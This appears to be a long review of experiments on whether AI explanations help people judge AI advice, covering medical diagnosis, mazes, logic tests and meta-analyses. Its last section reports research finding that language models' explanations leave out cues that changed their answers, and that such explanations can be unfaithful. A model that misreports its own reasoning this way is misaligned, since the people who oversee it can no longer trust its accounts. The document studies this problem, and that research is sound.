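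The text treated unclear signs as definite more often than it mentioned signs that were not there, which was rare. In one case, the network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation said, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and the mole did look somewhat irregular, so a reader without medical training could not easily see that the argument was weak.

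Xu and colleagues suggest that text is persuasive because it takes little effort to follow. Readers have to interpret a heat map and compare similar images for themselves, whereas a paragraph gives them the conclusion and the reasons together. Readers may also start to see an irregular border once the paragraph mentions one. The experiment did not test these ideas, and the instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. GPT-4V is also several generations old, and a current model that expressed more doubt might affect people differently.

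The AI's help also raised lay participants' confidence, but by only 1.5 per cent on average. When the AI was wrong, however, the confidence of those who read written explanations matched their accuracy less well. They were more likely to be sure of a wrong answer, and so had less reason to ask for a second opinion.

### Whether physicians resisted wrong advice

The physicians had a harder task. They saw 12 photographs, could enter up to three diagnoses for each, and chose from a wide range of skin diseases. The network was correct about 79 per cent of the time. The physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5 per cent of cases without the network's help, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points with it.

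When the AI was wrong, its advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the four displays. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians rely on their own expertise and resist wrong advice. This may be true, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it, because the physicians were right only about one time in nine without help, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who switched from her own wrong diagnosis to the AI's would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. In the trial with biased models, clinicians started with much higher accuracy, and the models lowered it.

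The physicians also made limited use of good advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right in about 33 per cent of cases. Even if the AI was right in all of those cases, the physicians ranked its answer first in only about two fifths of the cases it got right. They listed the right diagnosis among their three answers in about 60 per cent of cases, so they often considered the AI's suggestion without ranking it first.

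Explanations did not add to the physicians' gains. Their first diagnosis improved by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with written explanations, the smallest gain of the four displays. On average, clinicians performed best with only a prediction, as Zewe reports, but the difference between that display and written explanations could be due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with written explanations to 4.4 points better.

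Physicians' confidence rose by about 3 points with heat maps or text and did not change significantly with the other displays. With text, their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI), and this benefit remained when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues think that physicians were wary of the text and therefore thought harder about each case. If so, the same kind of explanation helped physicians judge their own answers, although it made lay people worse at judging theirs.

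### Expertise and the order of advice

The lay people and the physicians did different tasks, so a direct comparison cannot show that expertise made the difference. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They counted participants as deferential if the AI was also right on every case they got right. The proportion of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, and was also higher among people with less knowledge of skin disease.

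This measure does not separate deference from lack of knowledge. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and is right 11.5 per cent of the time. If the AI gets two cases wrong, the probability that she also gets both wrong is 0.885² = 0.78, so she will usually look deferential. Students know less than physicians, so more of them would look deferential even if they were no more inclined to follow the AI. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate without help (65.8 per cent) than the rest (72.5 per cent), although it is less severe there because the task was easier.

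Xu and colleagues still reasonably suggest that expertise could help, because a physician who already has a diagnosis in mind can check an explanation against it, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion. This fits the bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues, where incorrect explanations did more harm to people who knew less about birds.

The researchers also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. In half of the conditions, participants decided alone first and then again with the AI's help. In the other half, they saw the AI's answer first, decided, and then reconsidered after it had disappeared from the screen. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for either lay people or physicians.

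The proportion of lay people who were deferential was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first, but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who saw written explanations. Columbia DBMI describes this as a weakness in the protection that expertise provides. The warning is plausible because a physician who reads a fluent argument before forming her own view has nothing to check it against. But the evidence for it relies on the same imperfect measure of deference and on only about 19 physicians for each combination of display and order.

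### Separating the prediction from its explanation

An explanation normally comes with a prediction, so measuring what the explanation adds requires also testing people with the prediction alone. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2023), 116 clinicians diagnosed magnified images of melanomas and nevi, first without AI, then with an AI's predictions, and finally with the predictions and explanations.

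The network first looked for characteristics that dermatologists recognise, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a mole, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two signs of melanoma. The explanation listed the characteristics it had found and outlined them on the image. Unlike GPT-4V's text, this list was the actual basis for the diagnosis, but it did not show how the network had recognised each characteristic.

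| | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (average for the two diagnoses) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Seeing the model's prediction improved clinicians' accuracy by 6.1 points, and adding an explanation improved it by another 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. With explanations, 52 clinicians did better than with predictions alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. The phases always came in the same order, so practice could also account for some of the small improvement.

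Clinicians agreed with the AI significantly more often when they saw explanations. Their agreement with wrong predictions rose by an estimated 4.8 points, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so the study does not establish that explanations increased overreliance. Because there were only two diagnoses to choose from, clinicians who rejected a wrong prediction were always right. The recovery rate, the share of wrong predictions they corrected, therefore fell from 37.0 to 32.1 per cent. If the AI was right on about 81 per cent of the images, as it was in a separate test, agreement with its right predictions must have risen from roughly 80 to 82 per cent. These estimates resemble the results for lay people in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, where agreement rose slightly and recovery fell slightly.

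Explanations had much larger effects on how clinicians felt. Compared with predictions alone, they raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12 per cent and their trust in the AI by 18 per cent. Trust was about the same whether the AI displayed high or low certainty. When clinicians and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher the more the AI's reasons overlapped with those the clinicians had given in the first phase (correlation 0.23). Clinicians apparently trusted explanations more when they found them plausible.

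Chanda and colleagues see the increase in trust as an advantage because it could encourage clinicians to adopt the system. That would help patients only if trust rose mainly when the AI was right, and the agreement figures show little evidence of this. Clinicians with more experience examining magnified images benefited slightly more from explanations, while those who rarely examined such images were less accurate with explanations than with predictions alone.

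A follow-up with 76 dermatologists was more favourable. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports accuracy of 79.9 per cent with predictions alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations, a statistically significant difference. Together, the two studies are compatible with a small benefit for specialists. But the 2.8-point gain could have come from dermatologists catching more of the AI's mistakes or accepting more of its right answers.

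### What the pooled evidence measures

Individual experiments have produced both gains and losses, so researchers have combined them in meta-analyses. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers 33 studies from 27 papers. In each study, people chose between answers that were either right or wrong, and separate groups received different kinds of support. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people used several kinds of support, as the clinicians in the melanoma study did, because practice with one kind could affect results with another.

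Haag made two comparisons. The effect sizes are standardised mean differences, meaning the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

| Comparison | Participants | Effect size | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained predictions against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained predictions against predictions alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

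If individual accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, showing people the model's predictions with explanations would raise their accuracy by about 5 points over working without help, but by only about 1 point over seeing the predictions alone.

The larger effect does not show that explanations help, because it comes from comparing people who received both predictions and explanations with people who received neither. In the melanoma study, clinicians did 7.0 points better with explained predictions than without AI, but 6.1 of those points were already there in the middle phase, when they saw the prediction alone. Without that phase, the whole gain might have been attributed to the explanations.

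The smaller effect, which compares explained predictions with predictions alone, is the relevant one for explanations, and it depends on the quality of the studies. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which is the risk that its design or reporting distorted the result. Common problems included not describing how participants were assigned to groups, excluding participants after assignment, and possibly reporting results selectively. Seventeen studies had a low risk, 12 raised some concerns and four had a high risk. The effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. The low-risk result was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

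The comparison with no help did not have this weakness, because the effect was larger in low-risk studies (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37). The evidence that people do better with an AI's explained predictions than with no help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the explanations contribute anything.

Haag's other checks suggest that the average effect of explanations is small. Leaving out any single study hardly changed it, and a statistical test found no sign that researchers had failed to publish unfavourable results. Haag's earlier analysis, with about half as many studies, also estimated the effect at 0.09, but its confidence interval just included zero. Feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals did not differ significantly in their effects.

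The meta-analysis pools only the share of decisions that people got right, so a small average effect could still hide large changes in behaviour. It does not measure whether people caught more of the AI's mistakes or followed more of its answers, whether right or wrong. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, written explanations improved lay people's overall accuracy more than any other display did, but also led them to make the most errors when the AI was wrong.

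## When an explanation helps a person catch a wrong answer

A lay person who reads in an AI's explanation that a mole has an irregular border can check the claim only by judging the border herself, which is a large part of diagnosing the mole. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort. Some researchers think this difference in effort is the main reason explanations so often fail to help people catch mistakes, and they have found tasks in which explanations do help.

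### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, though not necessarily consciously.

Suppose a model is wrong 20 per cent of the time and following a wrong answer costs the reader 1. Relying on the model then costs her 0.2 per answer on average, so a check that always finds the error and lets her correct it is worth 0.2. She will check if the effort costs her 0.1 but not if it costs 0.3. In general, checking pays when

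cost of checking < error rate × chance that the check finds the error × cost of an error.

A check that finds only half of the errors is worth 0.1. If the model improves until it is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, even a perfect check is worth 0.05, so a reader who used to put 0.1 of effort into checking would sensibly stop. Explanations therefore need to be easier to check as models become more accurate.

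The reader can also ignore the model and do the task alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues studied all three choices in five maze experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot study. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

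The invented costs in this table show what the theory predicts.

| Situation | Rely on the AI | Check the explanation | Solve the maze alone | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, highlighted path | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Check or solve |
| Large maze, no explanation | 0.2 | – | 0.5 | Rely |
| Large maze, highlighted path | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Check |
| Large maze, written directions | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Rely |
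| The same, but an error costs 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Check |

The results mostly matched what the researchers expected. In the first experiment, highlighted paths reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 × 50 squares) but made no detectable difference in the smallest (10 × 10). They also made none in medium mazes (25 × 25), where the researchers had expected a benefit. In the second experiment, some people were given the path as written directions ("left, up, right") instead. They followed more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who had no explanation. In the fourth experiment, people followed fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

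In the third experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer. People evidently don't defer to an AI when its mistake is obvious. But a system that could mark its own mistakes could correct them instead. Even with the ordinary highlighted paths, anyone who traced a path to its end could see every error, and few real explanations make that possible. The experiments therefore show that people will use an easy and conclusive check, but not that existing explanation methods provide one.

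### What makes an explanation checkable

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation lets a person and an AI together outperform either one alone only if it helps the person verify the AI's answer. In one of their examples, an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted article that gives his birthplace, so a person can check the answer by reading that sentence. In another, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. That highlight isn't enough to check the answer, because the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, which a person learns only by reading the rest of the review.

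An explanation can be checkable without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. A valid path through a maze proves that the exit is reachable, even if the AI found the exit in some other way. Conversely, a list of all the weights in a large linear model is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to verify a decision. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, although they think it can help people debug a model or learn its abilities over time.

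A faithful explanation can still help a person spot a possible mistake by showing that the model relied on a bad reason, such as a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld argue that this seldom helps much, for two reasons. First, models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible, so the explanation doesn't reveal the error. Second, an answer based on a bad reason may still be right, so a doctor who notices the mark must diagnose the patient from scratch and may reject a correct answer. For some questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation could let a person check the answer when making the decision.

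Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. All 29 results fit Fok and Weld's theory, but they classified the explanations after the results were known, so the list illustrates the theory more than it tests it. Outperforming both people alone and the AI alone is also a demanding standard, and an explanation can help people without meeting it.

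### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, measured how well people recovered from an AI's wrong answers on two very different tasks. In one, 80 university students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Each student saw ChatGPT's answers, six right and four wrong, in one of four displays, with 20 students per display.

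| Display | Right answers accepted | Recovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation written by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Stated probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw ChatGPT's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones than people who saw only its answers. They corrected 38 of 80 wrong answers, compared with 22 of 80 in the answers-only group. By the accuracy formula, about 16 points of their 24-point gain over that group came from accepting right answers and 8 from correcting wrong ones. They were also more accurate than the model, which got 60 per cent right. Nobody answered the questions without the AI, so it is unclear whether they also did better than people working alone.

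The ChatGPT prompt for these explanations called for a sentence or two about each of the four options, so a student who doubted the model's choice could read about the others and compare them with the text of the question.

The other task used visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight candidates to fill it. The 100 students, again 20 per condition, were right 24.6 per cent of the time without AI. When shown answers and written explanations from the language model Claude, students accepted 84.2 per cent of its right answers but recovered from only 16.2 per cent of its wrong ones, the lowest recovery rate of any display. Choosing at random would have given the right answer 12.5 per cent of the time. With stated probabilities, the recovery rate was 37.5 per cent.

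The differences in recovery on the puzzles fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), so the latest version of the paper treats them as descriptive and concludes that no single kind of support was consistently best. The first version had said that written explanations substantially suppressed recovery and that probabilities were significantly better. The LSAT result also needs caution, because Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for recovery and for accuracy, which probably means one set is a copying error.

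The difference between the tasks is consistent with the idea that the effort needed to check an explanation affects whether it helps. A student can compare a sentence about a logic question directly with the question, but has to translate a sentence about a puzzle back into shapes, as with the written directions for a maze. The experiments cannot confirm this, because the tasks also differed in the AI model and in what the explanations covered. In the puzzle task, each display also used its own set of ten puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six.

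### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

Explanations also improved accuracy in an experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2026). In it, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. Some worked alone, and the rest had help from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

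Radiologists with step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, 7.2 points more than those with the plain diagnosis and 9.7 points more than those with the list. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists with step-by-step explanations followed it 30.4 per cent of the time. Those with the plain diagnosis followed it 25.0 or 30.6 per cent of the time, depending on whether the short accompanying text was correct. These figures do not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

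Part of the gain came from GPT-4 being right more often when the prompt asked for a step-by-step explanation. It correctly diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients instead of 15. If radiologists accept nine tenths of correct diagnoses, that one patient could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in an analysis that controlled for the model's correctness. It had no significant advantage on the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, though Spitzer and colleagues note that this selection excludes the cases where the AI's help mattered most. After they controlled for the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage over the plain format was no longer significant (p = 0.081).

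Physicians were worst at catching mistakes when they saw the list of five diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their answer 63 to 80 per cent of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop considering other diagnoses. However, the list's first diagnosis was wrong for seven patients, compared with four or five for the other formats, so the wrong answers were not all for the same patients.

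### Explanations that people cannot check

Two experiments from 2026 tested how written explanations affect people who have little chance of verifying the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult entrance exam for engineering colleges. Each participant judged whether each of eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1 was correct, and four of the eight were wrong. Twenty-five participants saw each version of the display.

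The reasoning trace in the table is the text the model generated before its answer. False trust is the share of a group's accepted answers that were wrong. The figures for wrong answers accepted follow from the other results Palod and colleagues report.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | about 53% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | about 55% | 41.9% |
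| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | about 52% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75.0% | about 58% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | about 47% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues say that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, but by their own measure, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. That measure can fall even when people accept more wrong answers, as long as they also accept many more right ones, so the share of wrong answers accepted is a better guide to overreliance. That share was about 5 percentage points higher with one-sided arguments than with the answer alone, and about 6 points lower with arguments for and against. Each group saw only about 100 wrong answers, so these gaps amount to five or six answers and could be due to chance.

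In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from short personal records either whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. One group saw no explanation, and the other three saw one that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

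Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that it would fall as the explanations became more persuasive. They report that explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive texts slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. In this task, even a careful reader could confirm only that the explanation matched the student's record, because study time and parents' education don't settle whether a student will pass.

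### How much an explanation could add

Guo and colleagues propose estimating how much an explanation could help before testing it on people. Their proof that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from a post hoc explanation implies that any benefit must come from information that people have failed to use. With R again standing for an ideal reasoner's best expected score, the room for improvement is

R(input) − R(people's decisions).

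The second term is the score an ideal reasoner could achieve by seeing only what people decided without the explanation. The explanation's direct contribution is

R(people's decisions, explanation) − R(people's decisions).

Suppose half of a set of hotel reviews are fake. An ideal reader of the text would classify 80 per cent of the reviews correctly, and an ideal reasoner who saw only people's judgements would classify 60 per cent correctly, leaving 20 points to gain. If the explanation raises the reasoner's score to 65 per cent, it directly supplies 5 of those points. The other 15 can be gained only if it helps people notice more in the review itself. People may be unable to use the information in the explanation, so a final experiment measures how much they improve.

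Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their judgements captured only about a fifth of the useful information in the text, which left plenty of room to improve. LIME heat maps raised their accuracy by 10 points and similar examples raised it by 8 points. Heat maps that highlighted random words also raised it by 7 points, and the confidence intervals of all three overlap. Random highlights contain no evidence about a review, so people could not have gained those 7 points by using them to check the AI's answers. Fok and Weld note that the AI in this experiment was much more accurate than the people, who may have improved just by following it more.

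In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost no information that people's own judgements had missed, and their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted this failure. Researchers could run a pilot study without explanations, see what information people miss, and then choose explanations that supply that information.

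Guo and colleagues also dispute the claim that an explanation has to be verifiable. A summary of how often a model is wrong can help by leading people to rely on their own knowledge, even though it doesn't verify any particular answer. This is a fair objection to requiring verifiability in general. But such a summary is the same for every input, so people still need information about the particular case to tell which of the model's answers are wrong.

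### Alternatives to a one-sided explanation

The simplest alternative is to show how confident the model is. This takes little effort to read, but it helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. On the visual puzzles, the probabilities were often spread over several options, so people could tell when to be careful. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and people who saw the probabilities were no more accurate than people who saw only the answer.

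The AI's confidence can also determine whether to use its answer or the person's. Cohen and colleagues applied such a rule to the puzzle results, using the AI's answer when its confidence in its top two options differed by more than 10 percentage points and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent for the people and 60 per cent for the AI. They calculated this from the answers of the same 20 people, so the rule needs to be tested with new participants.

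Presenting the case for more than one answer has also been tried, with mixed results. Arguments for and against did best in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, and ChatGPT's comments on all four options did best on the LSAT. However, the list of five diagnoses seems to have made radiologists more likely to follow mistakes. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, explanations for both possible labels left accuracy unchanged on book reviews and lowered it by 2 points on beer reviews. Fok and Weld conjecture that several explanations help when they let people compare the options. For example, a path to one of three exits is little evidence that it is the closest, but a person shown the shortest path to each exit can compare their lengths.

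Designers can also make people think before they see the advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such measures, including a delay before the explanation appeared, reduced reliance on both wrong and right answers. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. Cohen and colleagues had 27 students commit to an answer to each puzzle before they saw the AI's. When the two answers differed, students who had been least confident switched to the AI's answer 81.8 per cent of the time, and the most confident switched 35.9 per cent of the time. Deciding first thus gives people a reason to keep their answer, which helps only if their confidence is justified. Seeing the AI's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent. The explanation that followed raised their confidence but left accuracy almost unchanged,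 at 48.8 per cent.

Finally, people can learn from feedback on whether each decision was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. Participants received feedback in only ten of them. The table compares the performance of people who had an AI and its explanations with that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Effect sizes are standardised mean differences, and negative values mean the combination did worse.

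| Condition | Results | Effect size | 95 per cent credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Feedback made no clear difference in conditions without explanations. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly if people can learn from outcomes when to trust the AI. But none of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could account for the pattern.

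Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether it had been right, but the explanations still didn't improve accuracy. Twenty decisions may have been too few to learn from, or the explanations may have contained nothing that distinguished right predictions from wrong ones. Outside experiments, feedback is often slower and less certain. A doctor who sends a patient home may never find out whether the diagnosis was correct.

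## Whether a language model's explanation of its own answer predicts what it does

In the experiments with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1, people used written explanations to decide whether to accept an answer. Such explanations could also help people anticipate the model's next answers. For example, if a language model rejects a loan applicant and gives debt as the reason, the bank learns something about how the model will treat other applicants with debts, provided the explanation is faithful.

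### How a language model produces an explanation

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The model produces explanations the same way as any other text. No separate part of the program records how the network reached its answer and reports it.

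When a language model explains an answer it has already given, it generates text that fits that answer. The explanation usually resembles one a person would give, because the training data contain many justifications written by people. When the explanation comes first, as in a chain of thought, the model computes the answer from text that includes the explanation. The explanation can then influence the answer, but the model might have given the same answer whatever the explanation said.

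Suppose "25 × 16 = 400" appeared so often in a model's training data that the model produces the answer from memory. When someone asks how it got 400, it responds that 25 × 10 is 250, 25 × 6 is 150, and the two add up to 400. Every step is correct, but the explanation is unfaithful because the model did none of these calculations to get its answer.

Further training does not necessarily correct this. Developers train models to give correct answers and responses that people rate highly, and an unfaithful explanation can meet both goals. Rewarding faithfulness directly is difficult because nobody has a record of the model's true reasons to check the explanation against. But the explanation may still be accurate. A network that gives debt a lot of weight when it assesses applicants may draw on the same learned associations when it generates text about them. Only experiments can show how often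 this happens.

### Causes that explanations leave out

In one common test, researchers add a cue to a question and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. For example, they might add "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question. If the model answers C without this sentence and B with it, the sentence changed the answer, and an explanation that doesn't mention it leaves out a cause.

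Turpin, Michael and colleagues used hidden cues in this way in 2023 and stated their result in their paper's title, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In 2025, Chua and Evans applied the approach to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The test is powerful because the researcher knows one cause of the answer for certain. It is also narrow, because an explanation that omits the cue may still describe the model's other reasons correctly, and the result does not show how faithful explanations are without a planted cue.

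The test has also become less informative as models have improved. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the newest models increasingly resist such cues. If a cue changes an older model's answers to 300 of 1,000 questions but a newer model's answers to only ten, researchers have just ten of the newer model's explanations to check. The newer model may still be just as likely to leave the cue out of its explanation when the cue does affect its answer. The paper quotes Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning text was faithful.

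### Which steps of the reasoning matter

People might hope to understand a reasoning model by following its working-out from one step to the next. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps influence later ones. They treated each sentence as a step and traced its influence by deleting it. A sentence s_t depends on an earlier sentence s_c if

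M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1}) ≉ M(q, the same sentences without s_c),

where M is the next sentence the model generates after the question q and the sentences shown, and ≉ means that the two results differ in meaning. The researchers made the model always pick the most probable token, so that only the deletion could change the result. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or less counted as a change and a rating of 8 or more as no change.

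Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 multiple-choice questions about the reasoning text that two models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote while solving 15 school mathematics problems. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. Participants had to pick the influential sentence, and as a hint they saw how the target would begin without that sentence.

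Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and nobody scored above 48 per cent. A scientific education, experience with AI and extra time made no detectable difference. On half of the questions, at least 50 per cent of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only 40 per cent of the time.

Participants were right 37.8 per cent of the time for DeepSeek R1 and 20.9 per cent for Qwen3-32B, a large difference that the average does not show. They could therefore follow DeepSeek R1's text to some extent, but did worse than guessing with Qwen3-32B's. Levy and colleagues nonetheless describe the failure as universal.

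In one problem, a man called James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find". Another sentence before the target had repeated the figures from the problem. Deleting it did not change the target, although it seems the obvious influence.

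This example also shows two limits of tracing influence by deletion. Deleting a sentence can show that it affected what the model generated next. But if the deletion has no effect, the model may still have used information in that sentence, because the same information may be available elsewhere, as the distance was here in the problem itself. The method also measures the effect on the next sentence, not on the final answer. Without "let me break this down", the model might have mentioned the 60 metres one sentence later and reached the same total.

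Researchers who trace computations inside a network face similar limits. They may find one route to an answer and miss a parallel one, and the network may use a different route on the next input.

People may therefore still learn something useful from reasoning text despite the poor scores. Someone could misjudge why the model produced a particular sentence and still correctly conclude that the model multiplies the number of sprints by the distance. To test whether people can use an explanation this way, researchers have to ask them to predict the model's answers.

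### From one answer to the next

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes how to apply counterfactual simulation to written explanations. In its notation, h(x′) is the output a person expects for a changed input x′ after reading the explanation. If the explanation gives no basis for an expectation, h(x′) is ⊥ and the input is called "unsimulatable".

Explanations can then differ in generality and precision. Generality is whether they show how the model handles inputs other than the original one. Precision is whether the outputs a person expects from them match the model's real outputs.

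In an invented example, a model answers "yes" when asked whether a camel can go a week without drinking, and explains that desert animals can survive for long periods without water. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" to the same question about a desert tortoise, but could not use the explanation to predict its answer about whether a goldfish can live in the sea. If the model answers "no" for the tortoise, the explanation is imprecise about the model, even though it is a reasonable statement about animals. A vaguer explanation, such as "camels are well adapted to their habitat", would cause fewer wrong predictions because it supports hardly any predictions.

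High precision does not show that the explanation helped, since the reader might have predicted the answer without it. Mayne and colleagues therefore measured simulation gain, as Hase and Bansal had done with classifiers of text and personal records. They also divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

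Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79. The simulation gain is 0.09, the largest possible gain is 0.30, and the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, which means 30 per cent fewer wrong predictions. A normalised gain of 1 means that every prediction is right with explanations, and a negative value means that the explanations cause more mistakes than they prevent.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. In six of the datasets, the model made a yes-or-no judgement from a short description of a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave the company. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

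For the six datasets about people, the changed question described another real record that differed from the original in at most two features. Earlier methods often changed a single feature, which can produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues tried one such method, it generated a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

The predictors in this study were five other language models, not people. Each saw the original question, the answer and the changed question, and predicted the new answer once without the explanation and once with it. These are the average results for some of the models they predicted:

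| Model whose answers the predictors guessed | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with normalised gains from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The predictors could not have done this well just by working out the correct answers, because the models were often wrong. On the six datasets with known answers, even GPT-5.2 was right only about two thirds of the time.

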